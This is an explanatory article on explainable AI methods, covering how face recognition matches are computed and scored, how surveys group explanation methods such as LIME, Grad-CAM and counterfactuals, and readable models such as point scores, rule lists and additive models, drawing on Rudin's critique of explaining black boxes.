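# Explainable AI methods: how machine learning models are explained, and what they can tell a person matched by face recognition

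## What a model explanation is, and how face recognition works

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods for showing people why a machine learning model gave a particular output. Work on the problem goes back to expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from hand-written rules. It then slowed for decades, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) attributes its revival to users who did not trust AI applications or declined to use them. The models had also changed. According to *Explainable AI* (Linardatos, Papastefanopoulos and Kotsiantis, 2020), deep learning began to dominate accuracy tests around 2012, and as accuracy rose, the path from input to output became harder to follow.

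These methods are difficult to apply to face recognition. A face recognition system compares two photographs and returns a score for how similar the faces are, and a border officer or detective then acts on that score. The person who most needs an explanation is often someone the system has matched with a stranger or failed to match with their own passport photo.

### What a trained model is

A machine learning model is a function that takes features, which are measurable facts about a case, and produces an output. For a credit scorer, the features might be an applicant's income, debts and missed payments, and the output might be an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. A programmer chooses the function's general form, which contains adjustable numbers called parameters, but doesn't set their final values. A training procedure changes them gradually until the outputs fit a large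 set of past cases with known results. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed.

Some functions of this kind are easy to read. Suppose a credit model computes a score as 2 × income − 3 × debt, with both amounts in thousands. Anyone can see that an extra thousand of debt lowers the score more than an extra thousand of income raises it, and a refused applicant can recalculate their own score. A model that is simple enough for a person to read in this way is called interpretable.

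A deep neural network has the same outline but is much larger. It passes its input through a long series of layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. For an image, the features are the pixels. A colour photograph 112 pixels on each side, a common size for face networks, becomes 37,632 numbers, and the network can have tens of millions of parameters. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there are too many parameters for a person to make sense of, because none has a meaning of its own and the output depends on all of them together. Linardatos and colleagues therefore class deep networks as black-box models, along with ensembles, which combine the outputs of many smaller models.

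Secrecy can also make a model a black box. Companies that sell face recognition submit their algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, as compiled software libraries, and NIST measures their accuracy without describing how they work. Commercial face recognition models are usually both secret and hard to understand, and publishing the code would remove only the secrecy. *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization* (John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar), a survey of methods for looking inside face networks, notes that these models beat people on some benchmarks although nobody understands how they work, so nobody can predict how they will react to unfamiliar inputs.

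### What counts as an explanation

Researchers have never agreed on a single definition of interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as a system's ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Miller uses a definition from an earlier survey by Biran and Cotton, "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". A clear but misleading account might meet the first definition, which doesn't specify what must be presented, but it would fail the second if it got the cause wrong. Neither definition includes a way to measure interpretability, a gap that Linardatos and colleagues criticize.

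The term "explainability" is used even less consistently than "interpretability". Miller treats the two as synonyms. Linardatos and colleagues report that most researchers do the same, but they distinguish the terms themselves: interpretability concerns the visible relation between a model's inputs and outputs, explainability concerns its internal workings, and a model can have either without the other. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) objects that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, and that review papers have failed to separate designing an interpretable model from explaining a black box.

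A person can read an interpretable model's computation directly. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, run after training, that may describe what the model did incorrectly. Nearly all explanation methods available for face recognition are post-hoc. They differ in what access to the model they need and how much of its behaviour they cover.

Miller adds two points that help in judging any of these methods. First, an explanation is different from a justification, which argues that a decision was good without necessarily describing how it came about. A bank clerk who tells a refused applicant that people with heavy debts often default has justified the refusal, but has not explained it if the model in fact reacted to the applicant's postcode. Second, people who ask "why?" nearly always want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and the right answer depends on the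 alternative they have in mind. For example, "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" and "Why did you refuse me rather than my brother, who earns the same?" call for different facts about the same refusal.

Many systems work without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim give postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples, and argue that explanation is unnecessary where mistakes have no serious consequences, or where people have studied and tested the problem so well that they trust the system despite its imperfections. They trace the need for explanation to incompleteness, meaning that the quantity the system was built to optimise leaves out something people want from it, such as fairness or safety in situations nobody listed. Unlocking a phone with its owner's face comes close to the well-tested case, but a police search with a blurred still from a shop camera does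 not, because the consequences are grave and no tester can list in advance all the ways the picture might mislead.

### Who reads the explanation

Developers read explanations to find faults in a model. They have its internals, thousands of test cases and as many hours as the budget allows, and they can accept a technical answer. John and colleagues had such readers in mind when they ran a user study on which visualisations AI practitioners find useful.

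Operators, such as passport officers, police analysts and bank clerks, use the system but did not build it. They usually have one case in front of them and must decide whether to rely on the output. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the explanation users need depends on their expertise and the time available, and an officer with a queue of travellers has only seconds to decide.

The affected person is the one the decision is about. This person typically has no access to the model, no training in machine learning and no other cases for comparison, and wants to know whether the decision was wrong and how to contest it. In *XAIface*, the report of a European research project on explaining face recognition, Mirabet-Herranz, Winter and colleagues say that being able to explain decisions to those directly or indirectly affected is a key aspect of explainability.

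An explanation that satisfies one of these readers can be useless to another. Miller argues that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what helps a lay person, and that most XAI researchers still rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He also observes that when the person giving an explanation wants to build trust and the person receiving it wants to understand, a convincing explanation may serve the giver better than the true cause. An agency defending a face match is in this position towards the person it matched.

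### From photograph to match

The demonstration system that Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues built follows the usual design of modern face recognition, which has five steps.

1. Detection. A detector, itself a neural network, finds the face in the photograph and marks a box around it. If it misses the face, nothing later can repair the loss.
2. Alignment. Software locates landmarks such as the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the landmarks sit in standard positions. Two photographs taken at different distances, with the head tilted differently, become roughly comparable.
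3. Embedding. A deep network turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, the embedding. The demonstration system uses ArcFace, a widely used method of training face networks, with a network of about 100 layers; ArcFace embeddings commonly have 512 numbers.
4. Similarity score. The system compares two embeddings and computes one number for how close they are.
5. Threshold. If the score reaches a value that someone has set beforehand, the system declares a match.

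Nearly all of the learning happens in the embedding step. Developers train the network on photographs of many thousands of people, each labelled with an identity. Training adjusts the parameters until embeddings of the same person point in nearly the same direction and embeddings of different people point in different directions. The traveller at the gate was probably never in the training photographs, so the network cannot simply output a name, as an animal classifier outputs "dog". It has to place the new face in a space where the distance between two photographs already indicates whether they show the same person.

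The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ with $n$ numbers each,

$$\text{score}(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

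An example with two numbers per face shows how the comparison works. Suppose the probe, the photograph in question, has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and two stored photographs have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three embeddings have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing. The probe and the first stored photograph score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The probe and the second score 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. With a threshold of 0.7, the system declares a match only with the first photograph.

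A score of 0.96 is a geometric quantity, not a 96% chance that the photographs show the same person. The same score can be strong evidence from one algorithm and weak evidence from another, so interpreting it requires knowing the threshold and the algorithm's error rates at that threshold.

### Verification and identification

Verification compares one face with one claimed identity. A phone checks whether the face in front of it belongs to its owner, and a passport gate compares the traveller with the photograph in the passport. The comparison produces one score and a yes-or-no result.

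In identification, the operator submits a probe without claiming whose face it is. The system compares the probe with every photograph in a gallery, which may hold millions, and returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring photographs, in order. NIST (2021) distinguishes two kinds of search. With a threshold above zero, which NIST calls identification, the list contains only candidates whose scores reach the threshold, so it may be empty. With the threshold at zero, which NIST calls investigation, the system returns a fixed number of top candidates whatever their scores, and a human examiner reviews them.

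In the toy example, a search with the threshold at 0.7 returns one candidate and an investigation search returns both. An investigation search always returns somebody, even when the person in the probe is not in the gallery, so a person's place at the top of the list shows only that everyone else scored lower.

### Error rates and current accuracy

Two rates measure a verification system's errors. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system declares a match. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it declares no match. Moving the threshold to lower one rate tends to raise the other. In the toy example, lowering it to 0.5 would also accept the 0.6 pair, and raising it to 0.97 would reject both pairs. No threshold eliminates both errors as long as some different-person pairs score higher than some same-person pairs.

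Searches have corresponding error rates. NIST measures the false negative identification rate by searching for people who are in the gallery and calculating the share of searches in which the right photograph does not appear on the candidate list at or above the threshold. It measures the false positive identification rate by searching for people who are not in the gallery and calculating the share of searches that return anyone at or above the threshold. The false positive rate depends on the size of the gallery as well as on the algorithm, because each extra stored face is another chance of a false match.

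NIST publishes the most widely cited figures. Its tests used to be called the Face Recognition Vendor Test. According to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page, NIST has since split them into one programme for recognition, FRTE, and another for other kinds of face analysis. For one-to-one comparisons, the tables in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* report results with each algorithm's threshold set so that its overall false match rate is 0.00003, or three false matches in 100,000 comparisons of different people. Because this rate is the same for every algorithm, readers can compare how often each one fails to match two images of the same person.

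The best systems make few mistakes with good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives an error rate of about one in 1,000, depending on conditions, for cooperative uses such as phones and passport checks. Large searches do about as well. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) lists a false negative identification rate of 0.15% for an algorithm by the Japanese company NEC, with false positives in one search out of 1,000. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* reports that in August 2025 the American developer ROC had a miss rate "just below 0.001 percent" for the top candidate in a gallery of 1.6 million. This is probably an error for a rate of 0.001, or one miss in 1,000, which would fit the other results.

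Accuracy was still improving in 2026. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in NIST's searches of a gallery of 12 million people, and that its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, though it did not publish the error rates. Singal (2026) reported that the leaders are now close together in accuracy, in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, and that differences between demographic groups persist, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

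Much less data exists on how accurate face recognition is with poor photographs. In 2018 NIST found error rates below 0.2% for good portraits in a gallery of 12 million. In the same evaluation, at least 10% of images were very old or of low quality. Searches with these images often found the right person, but with a score no better than a stranger's, so a human had to decide. Algorithms have improved a great deal since, and the 10% figure is surely out of date, but they still perform worse on bad pictures than on good ones. The Federation of American Scientists describes accuracy on surveillance images of uncooperative people as much lower than in controlled settings, and harder to measure. A person matched from a street camera therefore can't rely on any single NIST percentage to judge how likely the system was to be wrong about them.

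Image quality does not reliably explain an error after it has happened. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency show that photographs with poor quality scores often match anyway. According to NIST, false matches arise mostly because two people's faces are anatomically similar, and they occur even with pristine photographs. A poor photograph will therefore often be the wrong explanation to give someone whom a system has mistaken for somebody else.

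### Why a face match is hard to explain

A face match depends on a pair of images, unlike a credit score, which concerns one applicant and can be explained one feature at a time. The shape of the chin in the probe image raises the match score only if the network extracts similar features from the chin in the gallery photograph. With a different gallery photograph, another part of the same face may matter more. Many explanation methods were designed for models that assign one image to a class, whereas a face recognition system, as Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues point out, produces a similarity between two faces. The affected person may never have seen the other photograph. They may want to know why the system found a match at all, or why it matched them rather than the next candidate on the list.

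The embedding causes another difficulty because no number in it stands for a named feature such as an earlobe. John and colleagues warn that a network's internal representations often correspond to no concept that people would recognise. Human face examiners, by contrast, work from named features, including ears, as Hahn (2026) describes in *Facial Recognition Experts Can Identify You by … Your Ears?*, so an examiner can point to an earlobe and a colleague can disagree about it.

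The toy example shows that the individual numbers in an embedding mean little on their own. The score of 0.96 is the sum of 0.48 from the first number and 0.48 from the second. Rotating every embedding in the system by the same angle can turn (0.6, 0.8) into (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) into (0.96, −0.28). The score is still 0.96 because the angle between the two embeddings hasn't changed, but all of it now comes from the first number. Every other score and every match in the system also stays the same. If someone had labelled the first number "width of the nose" before the rotation, the label would now be wrong.

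## How explanation methods are grouped

Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, found more than 200 articles that aimed to develop new explanation methods. Surveys that group these methods share a few basic distinctions but differ on much of the rest, so the same method can fall into different groups in different surveys.

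### The dividing lines

In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers and found only three distinctions common to them: built-in or post-hoc, local or global, and model-agnostic or model-specific.

People can read a built-in explanation from the model itself, as with the two-term credit score, whereas a post-hoc explanation needs a separate procedure. Surveys also call built-in methods intrinsic, ante-hoc, white-box or transparent. Speith objects to "transparent" because a deep network with published parameters is transparent, yet nobody understands it. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, has a built-in explanation when it is small, but with enough branches it becomes a black box and people need post-hoc methods to explain it.

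A local explanation concerns one output, and a global one concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) connects the two by averaging local explanations over the data to get a global one. This average can hide effects that cancel out. If a feature raises half of all credit scores by four points and lowers the other half by four, its average attribution is zero, even though it affected every applicant. Ignoring the signs gives an average of four, which shows that the feature matters but not whether it raised or lowered a particular person's score.

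A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method uses the internals of one kind of model. Vilone and Longo apply this distinction only to post-hoc methods, because a built-in explanation always belongs to its own model. It is probably the most important distinction for outsiders, because customers of a vendor that keeps its model secret can only feed in altered inputs and watch the outputs. This can be slow. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that some such methods need thousands of runs for a single microscope slide.

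Vilone and Longo also group methods by the type of problem, the type of data and the form of the output. The type of data matters because people understand a change in salary but learn nothing from a change in the brightness of one pixel. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) gives a similar reason why most work on counterfactual explanations uses data in tables. The output can be numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture. Vilone and Longo consider numbers compact but dull and hard for many people to understand. They suggest rules for developers who want the model's exact logic.

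Innani and colleagues stress that these distinctions are independent in principle, so classifying a method by one does not determine how it is classified by another. In practice, most methods used for pathology images are post-hoc, model-specific and local.

### Four methods on every line

Four well-known methods illustrate these distinctions. A decision tree is itself the model being explained. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to a black box's outputs on altered copies of one input. Grad-CAM uses signals from inside an image network to colour the regions of the image that contributed to its output. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output.

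| Line | Decision tree | LIME | Grad-CAM | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Built-in | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| Scope | Global; local if one follows a single case | Local | Local | Local |
| Access | Does not apply | Model-agnostic | Model-specific (convolutional networks, a common type for images) | Usually model-agnostic |
| Data | Mostly tables | Tables, text, images | Images | Mostly tables, some images |
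| Output | Rules | Numbers, or a picture for images | Heatmap | An altered case, often in a sentence |

Some of these entries depend on how people use the method. A bank can train a tree to make its credit decisions or to imitate the black box that makes them. The rules might look identical, but the imitation is post-hoc and may be wrong about the black box. Counterfactual methods can also be either model-agnostic or model-specific. One method for random forests, which combine many decision trees, is model-specific because it uses the structure of the trees to find counterfactuals.

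LIME belongs to two groups if methods are grouped by what they return. Suppose LIME approximates the bank's score as 1.5 × income − 4 × debt for applicants similar to the refused one. This formula is a surrogate model, a simple stand-in that can estimate those applicants' scores. The coefficient −4 is also a measure of feature importance, because it shows how strongly debt affects the score for these applicants. A survey that puts each method in only one group therefore describes LIME incompletely.

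### Grouping by purpose

Linardatos and colleagues also use the technical distinctions, but they group methods mainly by purpose: explaining black-box models, creating interpretable ones, promoting fairness, and analysing how sensitive a model's outputs are to changes in its inputs.

About 70% of the 124 entries in the review's tables concern fairness (28) or sensitivity (59), two groups that many other surveys leave out. Of the rest, 32 explain black boxes and five create interpretable models.

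Linardatos and colleagues call fairness a "sub-domain" of interpretability. There is a reasonable case for this. People often want an explanation because they suspect discrimination, and *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness. Comparing error rates between groups also reveals something about the model as a whole, as a global explanation should. For example, a woman whom a passport gate keeps rejecting would find it useful to know that the gate rejects women more often than men.

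But she would not learn why it rejected her. Linardatos and colleagues concede that such testing gives no insight into the causes of a bias. Many of the other fairness methods they list are meant to change a model, not describe it. One example is reweighing, which adjusts how much each past case counts in training. Suppose a bank's records cover 100 applicants, half of them women. The bank approved 50 people, but only 10 were women. If sex and approval were unrelated, approved women would make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the records, but they make up only 10%. Reweighing divides the expected share by the observed one, so each approved woman counts 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 times. A model trained this way may be fairer, but reweighing doesn't explain its decisions.

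Explanation methods can help find unfairness. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) gives the example of a refused home loan, where LIME shows that gender contributed most to the refusal. But they are unreliable for this; *Beyond XAI* cites numerous critics who find that many explanation techniques lack what is needed to detect bias. If the bank has removed gender from its data but the model uses occupation as a substitute, no attribution will show gender. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which covers both explanation and fairness, groups explanation methods without a category for fairness methods. That seems the better choice, because finding unfairness is a use of explanation methods rather than a type of method.

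Traditional sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each input. Suppose a credit score is 2 × income − 3 × debt, and income and debt vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 2 (in thousands). Income contributes (2 × 3)² = 36 to the variance of the score and debt contributes (3 × 2)² = 36, so each accounts for half, even though debt has the larger weight. This is a global explanation in the usual sense, because it shows which inputs drive the scores across all applicants.

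Of the 59 sensitivity entries, 45 concern adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. One entry describes printed glasses that Sharif and colleagues coloured so that a face recognition network would misidentify the wearer. Linardatos and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples are meant to mislead a model rather than explain it.

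The mathematics doesn't separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Methods for producing either look for an input close to the original that gets a different output. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call counterfactual explanations "formally equivalent to adversarial examples", and Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for producing the two coincide. Freiesleben gives the example of a woman who was refused a loan. A counterfactual explanation is that she would have got it if her salary had been €5,000 higher and she had had one fewer loan. She would also have got it by claiming two more pets than she has, and that false application is an adversarial example.

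Freiesleben separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples by requiring that an adversarial example produce a wrong output and that a counterfactual be as close to the original as possible. Browne and Swift argue that a change explains something only if people can interpret it. On that view, the pets example explains that the model responds to pets, which a developer would be glad to know. An imperceptible pattern of altered pixels shows that the model is fragile but gives an affected person nothing to understand or dispute.

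### Rival schemes and their faults

Linardatos and colleagues also describe earlier schemes, including one from a 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues. Guidotti and colleagues sorted methods by the problem they solve: explaining a whole black box, explaining one outcome, inspecting a black box, or building a transparent model. They also recorded the type of explanation, the data and the kind of black box. They warned that most methods cannot interpret models that decide on unknown or latent features, which the model has formed for itself. The numbers in a face embedding are features of this kind.

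Arrieta and colleagues (2020) first separated transparent from post-hoc methods, then divided the post-hoc group by access to the model. As Speith describes their scheme, the next level includes explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. These categories can overlap because they describe different properties, such as the form of the output (visual) and the scope of the explanation (local). Speith notes that LIME plausibly belongs in all four, since it fits a simpler model, ranks features, can show the result as a picture and explains one output.

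Vilone and Longo avoid that mixture by keeping their criteria separate and arranging their review by output format. Grouping by format is useful to someone who already knows which kinds of explanation the reader can understand. But the format reveals little about how an explanation was produced, because two heatmaps may look alike even though one shows signals inside the network and the other shows the effect of hiding parts of the image.

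Speith attributes the differences between surveys to the criteria they use to group explanation methods. Some surveys group methods by how they work, which helps people who want to build new ones. Others group them by what they return, which helps people who need a method for an application. A third approach groups methods along independent dimensions, and a fourth combines all three. Each approach is defensible, but a person who relies on one survey will miss information that another would have supplied.

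Even surveys that use similar categories classify the same methods differently. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks, as perturbation-based and a related method, Integrated Gradients, as gradient-based. According to Speith's comparison, Samek and Müller do roughly the reverse. Linardatos and colleagues write that RISE, which makes a heatmap by hiding random parts of an image, works on any black-box model, but their table mistakenly lists it as model-specific. Someone using the table to find a method for a commercial model whose internals they can't access would wrongly rule out RISE.

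The most important thing the usual groupings leave out is whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Speith suggests adding faithfulness as a dimension and expects model-specific methods to do better on it, because they use what is inside the model. This is plausible, but Linardatos and colleagues cite work by Kindermans and colleagues in which three model-specific methods failed to give the theoretically correct explanation even for a simple linear model. A person choosing a method therefore has to look for tests of its faithfulness rather than rely on its place in a taxonomy.

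Speith proposes three remedies: a combined scheme whose categories may overlap, a searchable database of methods, and a series of questions that leads a user to a suitable method.

### Attempts at one scheme in 2026

*GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations; Zhong, 2026) labels the steps within a method instead of the method as a whole. A step can establish what the data mean, read the model's mechanism, record its outputs, run an additional analysis, or present the findings to a particular person. These labels distinguish the bank's two decision trees, since reading a rule from the tree that makes the decisions counts as reading the mechanism, while fitting a tree to imitate a black box counts as additional analysis.

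The framework also requires a record of each claim's source, assumptions and limits, and it marks missing steps as unresolved. If someone runs LIME on latent features, the calculation may be sound, but no step has established what the features mean to a person. An ordinary label such as "local, post-hoc" does not show that this step is missing. The evidence for the framework is still thin, because Zhong alone coded the three methods in its main comparison, chose them for their variety, and ran no user study. Nobody knows whether two people would label the same method alike.

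Schemes that cover fewer methods can be more exact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) covers only methods that split one output into a sum of contributions from the features. It puts them in a common notation, compares their mathematical properties, and adds a checklist for reporting results. Stefani and colleagues treat several heatmap methods as versions of one function, which takes a classifier, an image and a class and returns a score for each location in the image. The function takes only one image, so it would have to be changed to describe a face comparison.

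Researchers have not agreed on how to group explanation methods. Innani and colleagues put SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide a model's output among its input features, in a feature-based family separate from the perturbation-based one. But Stefani and colleagues use the perturbation-based label for a method that estimates the same game-theoretic values by sampling.

### Choosing by question

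A reader choosing a method does better to start from their question than from the name of a group. Speith cites Langer and colleagues, who expect people affected by a decision to want local explanations and regulators to care more about discrimination overall. Innani and colleagues likewise match methods to five clinical questions instead of recommending one method for everything. The main families answer the following questions.

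| Question | Family and examples | Access needed | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does this model reach its outputs? | Interpretable models: decision trees, rule lists, linear scores | The model itself | Rules or weights |
| How does the output change with one feature, on average? | Whole-model summaries: partial dependence plots | Inputs and outputs, many cases | A curve |
| Which inputs cause most of the variation in outputs? | Traditional sensitivity analysis | Inputs and outputs, the range of each input | A share of the variance for each input |
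| Which features raised or lowered this output? | Local attribution: LIME, SHAP | Inputs and outputs; SHAP also needs background cases | A number for each feature |
| Which features were enough to fix this output? | Local rules: anchors | Inputs and outputs | An if-then rule |
| Which parts of this image counted? | Heatmaps: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, RISE | Internals; for RISE, only inputs and outputs | A coloured image |
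| What would have changed this output? | Counterfactual explanations | Usually inputs and outputs | An altered input |
| Which known cases resemble this one? | Example-based methods: prototypes | Stored cases, often internals | Similar or contrasting cases |
| Does the model use a concept that people recognise, such as stripes? | Concept-based methods: TCAV | Internals, examples of the concept | A score for the concept |
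| What does this part of the network respond to? | Feature visualisation: deconvolution | Internals | Images of patterns |

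## Readable models and summaries of whole models

The credit score 2 × income − 3 × debt is easy to read because it has two terms and whole-number weights. Trained linear models often have dozens of terms, with weights such as 0.0731, so few applicants could work out their own score. A point score is a linear model with only a few conditions and small whole-number weights, so anyone can add it up on paper.

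### Point scores, rule lists and trees

Doctors have designed hundreds of point scores by hand, and training procedures can now find them from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that predicts whether police will rearrest a released prisoner within three years. It has five conditions. For example, two or more prior arrests add a point, an age of 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and an age of 40 or over subtracts one. A table converts the total into a risk, which is 26.9% for 0 points, 50.0% for 1, 73.1% for 2 and 88.1% for 3. Each extra point multiplies the odds of an arrest by about 2.7.

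A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Rudin's example, trained on records from Broward County, Florida, has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and then for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from the same county, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person.

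Short lists are hard to find because there are so many possible lists to search. The training procedure looks for the one that minimises

$$\text{share of past cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error. The search for the Florida list took less than a minute, because its designers had proved theorems that let the program skip most of the candidates.

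Programs usually grow decision trees greedily, picking the best question for the top, then for each branch, and never revisiting a choice. Rudin warns that greedy methods can use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy trees with trees from a program that searches for the best small tree. The searched trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate, but models of this kind took much longer to train.

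Even a small tree can mislead someone who reads the reasons for a decision directly from it. Suppose the first question in a bank's tree is whether the applicant owns a home, but the bank refuses anyone with debts above €20,000 whatever the answer. A refused homeowner who follows the path finds two conditions, although owning a home made no difference. *No silver bullet*, a reply to Rudin, argues that reasons people find by inspecting readable models can contain any number of redundant conditions, so these models need computed explanations too. For trees and rule lists, software can very quickly find a correct reason without redundant conditions, so people can still use these models if they add this step.

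### Additive models

In a linear model every extra thousand of debt lowers the score by the same amount, whether it is the first thousand or the fiftieth. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

$$g(E[y]) = b_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{\text{chosen } (i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected output, such as the probability that an applicant will repay, and $b_0$ is a starting value. Each $f_i$ is a curve for one feature, learned from the data. The last sum covers a few pairs of features that have a joint effect, for example when the same debt lowers the odds of repayment more at a low income. The function $g$ puts the output on a scale where contributions can be added. For a probability $p$, $g(p)$ is usually the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

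The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves from many small trees. According to Linardatos and colleagues, training for models of this type goes through the features in turn, which reduces problems from correlated features, and automatically selects useful pairs of features.

To explain one prediction, a person looks up the applicant's values on the curves and adds the results. An invented applicant might get these contributions:

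| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | +1.0 |
| Income | €28,000 | −0.4 |
| Debt | €15,000 | −1.1 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −0.9 |
| Years in current job | 6 | +0.3 |
| Income and debt together | | −0.2 |
| Total | | −1.3 |

A total of −1.3 corresponds to a repayment probability of $1/(1+e^{1.3})$, or 21%. If the bank requires 50%, it refuses the loan. The applicant can also see exactly what the model would have computed with different inputs. If the curve for missed payments gives +0.2 at zero, a clean record would have raised the total to −0.2 and the probability to 45%, which is still too low. If a debt of €5,000 gives +0.2 and the joint term falls to zero, the total becomes +0.2, the probability 55%, and the applicant gets the loan.

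### How readable models become unreadable

Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold seven things in mind at once, give or take two. An additive model with 100 features has 100 curves and 4,950 possible pairs of features. Each contribution is still exact, but nobody can hold the whole model in mind.

Engineered features, which developers compute from the original ones, cause a different problem because they are harder to understand. A developer might add debt squared, or debt multiplied by income, to help a linear model fit curved data. Billa and colleagues tested such a method and found that it captured relationships that plain linear models missed, but used many more terms. An applicant knows what their debt is, but not what it would mean to lower debt squared times income.

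Correlated features make the weights unreliable. Suppose that every home in a data set has 20 square metres of floor area per room, and that a model predicts prices in thousands of euros. The formulas 4 × area and 2 × area + 40 × rooms give every home the same price. In the first formula, an extra room adds nothing to the price unless it adds floor area, while in the second it adds €40,000 even if the floor area stays the same. Both formulas fit the data equally well, so there is no way to tell from the data which is right, and small chance differences in training may determine which one a homeowner is shown.

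### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Linardatos and colleagues write that there is a "clear trade-off" between a model's performance and how well people can understand its predictions. Rudin says it is a myth that this trade-off is unavoidable, at least for data whose features already mean something to people. She argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use a readable model instead of explaining a black box, if the readable model would do as well.

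The first step of the argument is that an explanation completely faithful to the black box would be a readable replacement for it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If the two agree on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a reader cannot tell which.

A model that matches another model's outputs can still misrepresent how the original works. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, in complicated ways. Both are correlated with race, so an imitation could give weight to race even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

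Rudin also argues that a judge who doesn't know what a score covers cannot combine it sensibly with other facts. COMPAS, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Another of Rudin's complaints is that long questionnaires lead to typing errors. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

Rudin expects accurate readable models to be common. Many different models usually fit limited data about equally well, and Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a readable one. This is a conjecture, but some cases support it. An additive model won a prize in a 2018 credit-scoring competition meant for black boxes with explanations. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% when the data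 were held fixed, and being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and improve the predictions.

The claim that explanations must be wrong is true of simplified imitations of a whole model, but not of every explanation. For example, "You would have got the loan with €10,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a black box, and the bank can check it by running the model again. Rudin objects to such statements for other reasons, mainly that what counts as the smallest change differs from person to person and that the data may leave out important facts.

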